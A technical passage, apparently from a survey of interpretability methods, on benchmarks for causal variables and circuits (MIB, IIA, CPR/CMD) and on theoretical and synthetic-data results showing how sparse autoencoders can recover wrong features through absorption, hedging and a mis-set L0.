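The indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the network's output with $\Pi$ set to its value on $c$ matches the algorithm's output with $X$ set to its value on $c$.

For two-digit addition, the algorithm adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if the result is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. Let the base be $17 + 25$, for which the carry is 1, and the counterfactual $30 + 47$, for which it is 0. Setting the carry to 0 in the base calculation leaves $1 + 2 = 3$ in the tens place and 2 in the ones place, so the algorithm outputs 32. The network should do the same after the swap. Other hypotheses about the chosen part predict other answers:

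| What the part holds | Predicted output |
|---|---|
| The carry | 32 |
| The sum of the ones digits | 37 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| Nothing the network uses | 42 |

The test works only because the two sums have different carries. With $31 + 48$ as the base and $30 + 47$ as the counterfactual, the carry would be 0 in both. The algorithm would then predict no change, so a part with no effect on the output would pass.

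Methods differ most clearly on multiple-choice questions. The next table gives results for Gemma-2 from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). The multiple-choice questions state the answer in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"), and the algorithm finds the position of the right option, then looks up its letter. Each cell gives the mean IIA across layers, in percent, with the best layer in brackets.

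| Variable | DAS | Masked neurons | Masked SAE latents | Full vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| City's language | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| Position of the answer | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Answer token | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

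On average across layers, masked neurons score higher than masked SAE latents on every variable in the table. In the best layer, the SAE latents score one point higher on three of them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE latents are no better than neurons as a unit of analysis, except for the continent variable in Gemma-2, and they describe the SAE results as highly variable. For the variables in this benchmark, this is evidence against the idea that SAE training finds the variables a network uses. The network may also use many features that are not in the table, and the latents could be right about some of those.

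The test's design favours DAS, which chooses directions to maximise nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. Testing on new examples guards against memorising particular pairs, but it doesn't show whether other subspaces would also pass. A sufficiently flexible featurizer can even appear to find a variable that the network lacks, so Arad and colleagues ask for extra checks on the non-linear versions of DAS that one team entered.

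At the best layer, replacing the full vector gives the predicted answer token every time, because all the relevant information passes through that point. A score near 100 there is therefore weak evidence that the featurizer has isolated anything. Comparing the featurizer with the full vector is more informative for the position of the answer, where DAS scores 93 and the full vector scores 77.

The carry scores are low for every method. On Gemma-2, DAS has a mean score of 31, compared with 29 for replacing everything. DAS does better on the larger Llama-3.1, with a mean of 54 and a score of 65 at its best layer. A low IIA score doesn't show whether the network adds numbers without carrying, carries in several places at once so that one swap isn't enough, or has a carry variable that the methods missed.

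### Scoring a circuit at many sizes

MIB's other track tests how well methods find the components that produce a behaviour. A typical method ranks the network's components, or the edges between them, by estimated importance. Keeping the highest-ranked ones gives a circuit of any chosen size. The standard example of a task is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the network must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The networks are Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and GPT-2 Small, and MIB includes only tasks on which a given network reaches at least 75% accuracy. Mueller and colleagues also trained a fifth network to contain a known circuit, which allows a direct check of the edges a method selects.

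To test a circuit $C$, the benchmark runs the network on the original prompt but gives everything outside $C$ the activations from a counterfactual prompt, such as one to which the answer is "John". Let $m$ be the logit (the score the network gives a token before converting scores to probabilities) of the right answer minus that of the counterfactual answer. Faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

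where $N$ is the full network and $\varnothing$ the empty circuit, with every component patched. Suppose the full network favours "Mary" by 4, and with everything patched it favours "John" by 3, so that $m(\varnothing) = -3$. A circuit that favours "Mary" by 2.6 has a faithfulness of $(2.6 + 3)/(4 + 3) = 0.8$.

Since a method produces circuits of every size, MIB summarises the whole curve. With $C_k$ the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the network, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

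$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk.$$

The benchmark approximates CPR and CMD from circuits that keep between 0.1% and 50% of the edges, along with the full network. A higher CPR is better, and the best CMD is 0. Mueller and colleagues propose two measures because people use "circuit" to mean either the part that makes the network good at the task or the smallest part that behaves like the network, including its failures.

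The difference between CPR and CMD is large in practice because faithfulness can exceed 1. If some components push towards the wrong answer, a circuit that leaves them out favours the right answer more strongly than the full network does. A method whose circuits have $f = 1$ at every size gets a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. A method with $f = 0$ for the smaller half of the sizes and $f = 2$ for the larger half also gets a CPR of 1, but its CMD is 1. CMD is the better guide for claims about the network's mechanism, since components that lower performance are part of it too.

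### The 2025 shared task and the results of 2026

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analyzing language models, ran a competition on MIB in 2025. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track. Most of the methods built on *edge attribution patching* (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each edge would change the output, without running the network separately for each edge. A common refinement, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the original and the counterfactual input.

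One team averaged the scores of several such methods. Another resampled the training data, discarded edges whose estimated effect kept changing sign, and chose the final set by integer programming. The remaining team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. These are their results on IOI, on test data that the entrants couldn't see:

| Method | CPR, GPT-2 | CPR, Qwen-2.5 | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 |
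|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Averaged scores | 2.43 | 1.88 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges | 1.89 | 1.71 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| Random circuit | – | – | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Arad and colleagues found that the best method depended on both the metric and the task. The stable-edges method did well on CMD overall, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09 (lower is better).

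The CPR and CMD in one row cannot describe the same circuits. If the average faithfulness is 2.43, its average distance from 1 is at least 1.43, yet the CMD in the table is 0.03. The same method therefore produces one set of circuits that greatly exceeds the network's performance and another that closely matches it. Anyone looking for "the" IOI circuit of GPT-2 has to decide first which kind they want.

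Results from 2026 widen the gap. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) present MAttr, a method that trains a ranking directly. Each training step draws a random circuit size, patches everything ranked below that cutoff, and adjusts the ranking so that the network keeps its original answer. In September 2026 they reported first place on MIB's official leaderboard with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next entry. On CPR, their main metric, a circuit that exactly matched the network at every size would score 1.

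Arora and colleagues themselves point out two flaws in CPR. First, logit differences have no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can make up for poor faithfulness at others. Second, large circuits dominate the area because it is linear in size. The stretch from 50% to 100% of the network counts for half of the score, while all circuits below 2% together count for about a fiftieth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25, because its circuit eventually includes the whole network. Arora and colleagues add a measure called compactness, which uses the share of inputs on which the circuit still scores the right answer above the wrong one, and weights sizes on a logarithmic scale. MAttr has the highest CPR in every setting they tried, but an older gradient method sometimes scores slightly higher on compactness.

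Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, scored MAttr's published circuits on MIB's public test data and found that most of its advantage on CPR came from overshooting the full network. Summed over twelve combinations of network and task, $1 - \mathrm{CMD}$ was 1.0 for MAttr and 9.1 for their own method, JuntaLearner, which gives an average CMD of about 0.92 against 0.24. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 in the shared task, on different test data, so the leader on CPR may do worse than chance on CMD. MAttr is still worth taking seriously, because its faithfulness rises earlier than JuntaLearner's as circuits grow, which is desirable in a method that locates a behaviour in a few components. Other researchers avoid the overshooting problem by reporting CMD alone, as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) does for Llama-3.1.

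### Circuits with backups

Faithfulness shows that a circuit can support a behaviour while the rest of the network receives misleading activations, but not that the intact network depends on that circuit. In GPT-2, attention heads called name movers copy the right name to the output in IOI, and a second group, the backups, takes over when the first is disabled. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of only 0.14 from patching the main name movers and 0.74 from patching the backups, the reverse of their actual importance. When they also held other downstream components at their original values to stop them compensating, the effects were 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

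Two additional scores, *kill* and *net*, measure the effects of patching the circuit itself. Kill is how much this patch reduces the behaviour, relative to patching all candidate components. Net is kill minus the average damage that the same patch does to other tasks. On Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, so its circuits contained heads that many tasks share, which kill alone would not have shown.

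Each method also tends to do better on the metric that matches its training objective. MAttr trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as faithfulness does, and it scored better than JuntaLearner's default setting on faithfulness in eight of fifteen combinations. JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit itself, as kill does, and it did better on kill in twelve. When two accounts of the same behaviour come from methods with different training objectives, a better score may reflect what each method was trained to optimise.

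### What the benchmarks take as given

In the variable track, the organisers write the algorithm. A high IIA supports that algorithm over alternatives that predict different outputs on the same pairs, but a low IIA doesn't identify the true algorithm. RAVEL makes a similar choice by treating country and language as separate attributes. The circuit track needs no algorithm, so its scores don't show what any component does. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) notes that MIB and similar datasets evaluate where a circuit is but don't score explanations of its parts. The nodes in MIB's circuits are also whole attention heads and MLPs, so the edges between them don't show connections between finer features, such as "Dallas" and "Texas".

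The choice of counterfactual inputs determines which components the test can detect. If a head does the same thing on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, and the head won't count as part of the circuit however much the network relies on it. When both prompts are multiple-choice questions in the same layout, for example, the test can't detect a component that recognises the layout. The choice also affects which methods do well. MIB patches with counterfactual activations, and on the IOI task with GPT-2, EAP had a CMD of 0.03 when it used the same kind of patch to compute its scores and 0.29 when it used average activations.

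The scores also depend on how the output is measured. Faithfulness in MIB uses only the logits of two tokens. Suppose the full network gives "Mary" a logit of 10 and "John" 6, while a circuit gives "Mary" 5, "John" 1 and "the" 8. The difference between the names is 4 in both cases, so the circuit has a faithfulness of 1, even though it would complete the sentence with "the". IIA in the variable track would detect that error because it is based on the answer the network gives, but it would not detect a change in the network's confidence that left the top answer in place.

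## Mathematical results: when sparse, stable or disentangled features can be wrong

Choosing features by a score finds the true features only if they score better than the alternatives. Nobody can check this for a language model, but in a small enough example researchers can write down the true features, construct an alternative set and compare their scores.

Suppose activations are built from some set of features, and a researcher tries to recover them with a criterion such as "reconstruct every activation with as few active latents as possible". The features are *identifiable* if the true dictionary meets this criterion better than any other, ignoring harmless differences such as the order of the latents. An identifiability theorem guarantees that no wrong dictionary does as well as the true one or better, but only for data that satisfy its assumptions.

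In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a weaker notion of identifiability that doesn't require knowing the true features. They call an SAE design identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same directions and latent values, up to order and sign. They treat this as a prerequisite for finding the true features, since a method whose runs disagree badly can't be recovering them reliably.

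### Sparsity: a parent and its child

Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The parent $p$ might stand for "starts with S" and the child $c$ for the word "short", so $c$ never occurs without $p$. Suppose that $c$ is present in a quarter of the inputs that contain $p$, and that each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. On inputs with $p$, the activation is then $p$ three quarters of the time and $p + c$ one quarter of the time.

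The true dictionary is $\{p, c\}$. An alternative dictionary, $\{p, p + c\}$, replaces $c$ with the sum of the two features. Both reconstruct every activation exactly.

| Dictionary | Active latents on $p$ | Active latents on $p + c$ | Average L0 | Average sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, $\{p, c\}$ | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Merged, $\{p, p + c\}$ | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

Ordinary SAE training penalises the quantity in the last column. Decoder columns must have length 1, so the merged latent writes $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ and must take the value $\sqrt{2}$ to produce $p + c$. The average is $0.75 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot \sqrt{2} \approx 1.10$, still below 1.25.

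An ordinary encoder can implement the merged dictionary. With $p = (1, 0)$, $c = (0, 1)$ and no biases, the encoder rows $(1, -1)$ and $(0, \sqrt{2})$ are enough. The first latent is 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$, and the second is 0 on $p$ and $\sqrt{2}$ on $p + c$. So the wrong dictionary is sparser and reconstructs the data equally well, and more data or longer training would not correct the error.

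The example depends partly on the two strengths being fixed. If they vary separately and the activation is $ap + bc$ with $a > b$, both dictionaries need two active latents. The merged dictionary still has the lower penalty, because its latent values sum to $(a - b) + \sqrt{2}\,b \approx a + 0.41b$ instead of $a + b$. If $b > a$, the merged dictionary would need a negative value for the $p$ latent, which a ReLU can't produce, so it reconstructs the activation less accurately.

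Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found this outcome in trained SAEs. They generated activations from four perpendicular features, each with strength 1, and trained an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only if another (the parent) was also present, the parent's latent stopped firing wherever the child was present, and the child's latent added the sum of both features' directions to the reconstruction. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features perfectly.

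The merged dictionary could be correct for another network, which might have one feature for ordinary words with S and a separate feature for "short" that happens to point along $p + c$. As with the two Dallas networks, the activations would be identical, so choosing the sparsest dictionary gives the same answer for both networks, and that answer must be wrong for one of them.

### Which interventions go wrong

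An experimenter who applies the merged dictionary to the network that uses $p$ and $c$ separately would probably give the label "starts with S" to the latent that writes $p$ and "short" to the one that writes $p + c$. The table compares what the experimenter intends with what happens.

| Input | Intended change | Correct result | Result with the merged dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| "short" ($p + c$) | Remove "starts with S" | $c$ | $p + c$, no change |
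| "short" ($p + c$) | Remove "short" | $p$ | 0, the letter goes too |
| "sand" ($p$) | Add "short" | $p + c$ | $2p + c$ |
| "sand" ($p$) | Remove "starts with S" | 0 | 0 |

On the word "short", the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network spells the word without using its feature for the first letter, and that the feature for the word does that job instead. The dictionary leads to these mistakes about each feature's role and about what acts on what, even though its reconstruction is perfect. If the experimenter tested ablations only on words like "sand", the "starts with S" latent would look faultless.

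The same thing happened with a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. On the word "short", a latent for that word fired instead of the main "starts with S" latent. It had about a fifth of the main latent's alignment with the letter direction but fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than ablating any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the letter direction from the latent and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones.

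### Hedging: too few latents

Absorption occurs when the SAE has room for both features. With too little room, the reconstruction error alone can pull a latent away from the true direction. Take an SAE with one latent and activations equal to $p$ with probability 0.3, $p + c$ with probability 0.1, and zero otherwise. The child is again present in a quarter of the parent's cases. Let the latent read and write along a direction at angle $\theta$ from $p$ towards $c$. The expected squared error is

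$$E(\theta) = 0.25 - 0.15\cos 2\theta - 0.10\sin 2\theta.$$

At $\theta = 0$ the latent matches $p$ exactly, and the error is 0.10 because the latent misses $c$ whenever $c$ occurs. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees. Mixing in some of $c$ makes the reconstruction slightly worse when $p$ occurs alone and much better when both are present.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) describe this problem in *Feature Hedging* and plot the same case. Adding a sparsity penalty didn't remove the mixing. The child never occurs without the parent, so tilting the latent toward the child doesn't make the latent fire more often. Features that are correlated without a strict hierarchy also mix, though a strong enough sparsity penalty can prevent this if the correlation is weak. If the correlation is negative, the latent picks up a negative component of the missing feature.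 When the two features were independent, the latent found the correct direction and the SAE's bias absorbed the average of the missing feature.

Widening an SAE reduces one error, hedging, but increases another, absorption. Matryoshka SAEs score well on absorption but have more hedging because their inner dictionaries are narrow. To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked how far the old latents' directions moved along the new ones compared with random directions. This movement was much smaller in wider SAEs but still above zero at 65,536 latents.

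### The wrong L0

An SAE with enough latents can still learn the wrong features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated data from 50 perpendicular features with random correlations, with an average of 11 active per input. An SAE with 50 latents and an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, but the mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88 at the same L0.

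The true dictionary would therefore rank below the wrong one on the usual plot of reconstruction against L0. It reconstructed the data less well than the wrong one at every L0 below 11, and no training method could have prevented this, because training and evaluation used the same criterion.

A short calculation explains why mixing pays. Suppose that features $f_i$ and $f_j$ are both present with strengths $m_i$ and $m_j$, but the limit lets only latent $i$ fire. With the true dictionary, the SAE misses $f_j$ entirely, which costs $m_j^2$. Now tilt latent $i$ slightly, so that it points along $f_i + \varepsilon f_j$, rescaled to length 1. The error becomes

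$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1 + \varepsilon^2}.$$

With both strengths equal to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error falls from 1 to about 0.80. On an input that contains $f_i$ alone, the tilt raises the error from 0 to about 0.01. Halving the tilt roughly halves the decrease in error on the first input but cuts the increase on the second to a quarter, so a small enough tilt lowers the average error however rarely the limit excludes $f_j$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that if some inputs contain more features than the limit allows, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, and training that starts from it will move away.

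The theorem covers perpendicular features and SAEs that have no biases and use the same weights for the encoder and decoder. In the proof, tilting the latent towards the excluded feature always lowers the loss, even if the two features are uncorrelated. But in the experiments, the trained SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features, and the latent tilted away from the excluded feature when the two features were negatively correlated. This may be because the trained SAEs had biases.

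Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but in the example with 50 features the SAE still learned many correct latents. An SAE whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training recovered the features, whereas one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many of its early mistakes.

For language models, nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 at which the decoder directions overlap least on average, since latents that share a mixed-in feature point in similar directions. In their synthetic data, this was the true L0. For the layers they tested in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the estimate was around 200, about where sparse probing performance also peaked. Most public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The overlap measure is itself a proxy, and its minimum was sometimes so broad that they could rule out very low values but not identify a single best value.

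Setting L0 to the right value would not prevent absorption. In the parent-and-child example, both dictionaries can reconstruct the data perfectly under a limit of 1.25 active latents, so training an SAE only on reconstruction under that limit would not favor the true one.

### Stability: the same mistake in every run

The merged dictionary $\{p, p + c\}$ has a lower loss than the true dictionary, so minimising the loss well favours the merged one in every training run. Different runs can therefore all learn the same wrong dictionary.

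Statisticians separate these two kinds of error. Let $d$ be a true direction, $\hat d$ the direction that a run finds, and $\bar d$ the average of $\hat d$ over many runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat d - d\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat d - \bar d\|^2 + \|\bar d - d\|^2.$$

The first term on the right is the variance, and the second is the squared bias. Comparing runs with each other measures only the variance. If every run returns $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ instead of $c$, the variance is 0 and the squared bias is about 0.59.

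The usual measure of agreement is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), the average cosine similarity between two sets of directions after the best one-to-one matching. The MCC is 1 between any two of these runs, but $(1 + 0.71)/2 \approx 0.85$ between a run and the true dictionary. Hedging is just as repeatable, because the 17-degree tilt uniquely minimizes the error.

Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement, because if two runs return different dictionaries, at least one is wrong or incomplete. When an SAE has fewer latents than the network has features, the dictionaries may just be incomplete, since two runs could find different true features.

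Two runs can also learn the same directions but differ in when their latents fire. Suppose that both learn four directions: $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. On the activation $(1.4, 1.4)$, the first run might use the first two directions, each with value 1.4, and the second run the last two, each with value 1. Both reconstruct the activation exactly with two latents, but they share no active latents. Nelson and colleagues prove more generally that different encoders can be equally accurate with the same fixed dictionary. In Pythia-160M, matched directions from two runs of a TopK SAE had an average similarity of 0.81, but only about 40% of the latents that fired in either run fired in both.

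### Disentanglement: rotating two Gaussians

A common way to look for separate factors is to search for coordinates that are statistically independent. This can leave the true factors completely mixed. Suppose that a program draws pictures from two independent factors, size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$, each with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Rotate them by 45 degrees:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

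Each new variable has variance $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$, and their covariance is $\tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0$. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are independent, just as size and brightness are. But a change of 1 in size alone changes both $u_1$ and $u_2$ by about 0.71.

We can't tell from the pictures which pair is right. A second program could sample $u_1$ and $u_2$ as independent Gaussians, undo the rotation to get size and brightness, and then draw the picture as the first program does. It would produce the same distribution of pictures. A method that recovers size and brightness is therefore right about the first program but wrong about the second, because each feature it recovers is a mixture of $u_1$ and $u_2$.

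Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extend this to almost any independent factors. Suppose there are at least two factors and their joint density is a product, $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, while

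$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{almost everywhere, for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

Changing any true factor changes every new one. The proof converts each true factor separately into a standard Gaussian, applies a rotation that mixes all the Gaussians, and converts each result back to the original distribution.

The theorem assumes that the method sees only the observations, without labels, and that the factors may produce the observations in any way. The second assumption is important because, as Locatello and colleagues point out, real data may have structure that a method can exploit. They conclude that disentanglement needs assumptions about both the method and the data. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they accept that some method may naturally settle on the true factors.

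They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

SAEs differ from the theorem's general case because they assume that activations are sparse sums. A rotation usually destroys sparsity. For example, if only $z_1$ is active, both $u_1$ and $u_2$ are non-zero, so a sparsity criterion can reject the rotated pair.

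SCR, TPP and RAVEL also fall outside it because they use labels. However, a network might still compute with $u_1$ and $u_2$ even if people have labelled size and brightness instead.

### When the features are identifiable

Assumptions about the data can break such ties. If the two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead of being Gaussian, a plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$ fills a square, and a plot of the rotated variables fills a diamond. At the diamond's top corner, $u_2 = \sqrt{2}$, which is possible only if $u_1 = 0$. The rotated variables are therefore no longer independent, so requiring independence now identifies the true axes.

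This is the idea behind *independent component analysis* (ICA). As Locatello and colleagues recount, Comon proved in 1994 that the components can be identified if they are independent and non-Gaussian and the observations are linear mixtures of them. No comparable result holds in general for nonlinear mixtures. Classical ICA also needs at least as many measurements as components, but a network in superposition has more features than dimensions.

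Dictionary learning allows more features than dimensions and relies on sparsity instead. Its *mutual coherence* $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary. Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that, for a known dictionary, a representation with $k$ active directions is the unique sparsest one if

$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

In *SynthSAEBench*, a benchmark with synthetic features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) estimate that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would have an average similarity of about 0.15 to their nearest neighbours. The largest similarity can't be below that average, so by this rough estimate the guarantee covers at most three active features. If the right L0 is anywhere near 200, it is far above that limit.

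This bound covers the worst possible combination of features, and typical combinations are easier. A later result by Wu and Yu, which also covers learning the dictionary, allows a number of active features proportional to $1/\mu^2$, or about 44 times an unspecified constant for $\mu = 0.15$. The result is local, so a different dictionary elsewhere could still do better.

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that a wide enough SAE recovers all the true features and no others in the limit where features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one. Otherwise, some features can shrink or vanish. A token such as "Canada" presumably activates several features at once, such as those for a country, a noun and the letter C.

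*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) doesn't require the number of features in advance. It identifies the smallest set of features that satisfies certain conditions, including a cap on how many features each data point contains and at least as many data points as features. For the parent and child, the true and merged dictionaries both have two members and explain all the data. Any theorem that guarantees a single answer must therefore exclude at least one of them by assumption.

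The theorem by Nelson and colleagues shows how that can go wrong. It concerns two SAEs that reconstruct the data well and satisfy three further conditions:

- The latents active on any two inputs, taken together, have directions that are close enough to perpendicular that the length of their weighted sum roughly matches the size of the weights.
- For any latent, two random inputs sometimes share that latent and no other, and any two latents sometimes occur on separate inputs with nothing in common.
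- The values of the active latents vary enough.

Under these conditions, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and latent values, and the difference disappears as the reconstruction error goes to zero.

The true dictionary $\{p, c\}$ fails the condition on shared latents, because two inputs that share $c$ always share $p$ as well and so never share $c$ alone. The merged dictionary satisfies it, because each input activates only one latent. If the parent and child also vary in strength together, the merged dictionary can satisfy the other conditions too. The theorem would then guarantee that runs agree on the wrong dictionary. Nelson and colleagues claim only that the runs agree, so this doesn't contradict them.

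Absorption can also occur when another classical condition, the *irrepresentability condition*, fails. It requires that inactive directions don't overlap too much with the active ones. When the active directions are perpendicular and have positive values, an inactive direction's cosine similarities with them must add up to less than 1 in absolute value. Suppose a dictionary contains $p$, $c$ and $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, and $p$ and $c$ are the true active features. The third direction's similarities add up to $0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41$, which violates the condition, so the penalty replaces $p$ and $c$ with the merged direction.

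*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) states that language-model dictionaries necessarily violate this condition because they have more directions than dimensions. This claim seems too strong, since such dictionaries can satisfy the condition when few enough features are active. The condition is still likely to fail in a language model with many active features and closely related ones such as "dog" and "golden retriever". Chaudhry and colleagues propose a modified penalty that finds the right active latents under idealised assumptions about training.

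Language models fit these conditions poorly, because concepts form hierarchies and occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also hold that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features, which leads to hedging. In their synthetic data, where every feature is linear by construction, none of the SAE designs they tested recovered the features perfectly. Many features may still be recoverable, as the two unrelated features were in the absorption experiment, but the theorems can't be used to identify which latents of a real SAE have recovered one.

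Interventions can help identify the true variables when observation alone cannot. In the example of the two Gaussians, if an intervention on size alone raises the variance of $z_1$ from 1 to 4, the distribution of brightness stays the same. In the rotated coordinates, both variances rise to 2.5 and the covariance goes from 0 to 1.5. The intervention changes just one variable only in the true coordinates. *Causal representation learning*, the study of how to recover causal variables from raw data, uses this kind of evidence to prove identifiability theorems. These theorems typically assume that each intervention acts on one variable and that the interventions together cover all of them.

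Researchers can intervene on a language model as often as they like, which is a large advantage over most sciences, but it is harder to make interventions that meet the theorems' assumptions. To change one feature and nothing else, an experimenter must already know the feature's direction. Editing the input doesn't require knowing the direction, but replacing "Paris" with "Tokyo" changes the country, the language and the continent at once. Ablating an attention head changes one component precisely, but the head may carry many features.

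## Experiments on synthetic data with known features

The parent-and-child example shows that a wrong dictionary can outscore the right one, but an SAE for a language model has to separate thousands of features at once. To test SAEs at that scale, researchers define a large dictionary, generate artificial activations from it, and train an SAE on the activations alone. They can then measure how closely the SAE's latents match the dictionary, and check whether the usual proxy scores agree with that measurement.

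### Building activations and scoring recovery

The simplest generator decides separately for each feature whether it is present, draws a strength for it, and adds up the results:

$$x = \sum_i b_i c_i f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $c_i$ is its strength, and $b_i$ equals 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise. The experimenter knows the directions and which inputs contain each feature, and can score an SAE on both.

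The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measured agreement between training runs above. Here it compares the directions $d_j$ of $L$ latents with the true directions of $N$ features:

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j \cdot f_i|,$$

where the sum runs over the best one-to-one matching.

F1 measures how closely a latent's firings coincide with the occurrences of its matched feature. *Precision* $P$ is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. *Recall* $R$ is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. F1 is $2PR/(P + R)$, and researchers average it over latents.

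The merged dictionary $\{p, p + c\}$ shows why both scores are useful. Suppose the parent $p$ is present on 100 inputs and the child $c$ on 25 of those. The latent that writes $p$ fires on only 75 of the 100 inputs, so its F1 is 0.86, but MCC misses this error because the latent's direction is exactly right. The latent that writes $p + c$ has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $c$, but its F1 is 1 if we match it to the child, because it fires exactly when the child is present. MCC would also miss a shuffled decoder, because shuffling doesn't change the set of directions.

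### 3,200 features in 100 dimensions

Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as features. The ratio of 32 features per dimension matches the ratio of latents to dimensions in their SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Earlier synthetic studies mostly used a ratio of about 2, which Korznikov and colleagues considered too easy. Each activation contains 20 features on average. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20 to match the data, so a wrong choice of either setting can't explain a failure.

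They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. This threshold is lenient, since it allows an error of up to 37 degrees and one latent can count as recovering two features. For example, if two features have a cosine similarity of 0.36, a latent halfway between them has a similarity of 0.82 with each, so both count as recovered.

On a version of the data where all features are equally frequent, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs explained 67% of the variance, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features.

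In the other version, firing rates are heavily skewed, as they seem to be in language models. The rarest features appear in about one activation in 300,000 and the most common in about one in 16. Three of the four architectures explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43% of the features.

These percentages count rare and frequent features equally. Under this distribution, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for about 99%. If TopK found mainly frequent features, it missed more than half of the dictionary but very few of the firings on a typical input. A researcher who wants to know what a model usually does could ignore most of the missing features, but one looking for a dangerous behaviour that the model rarely shows could not.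 In the version with equal rates, the missing features cannot be discounted as rare, because every feature is present about once in 160 activations.

### How hard this test is

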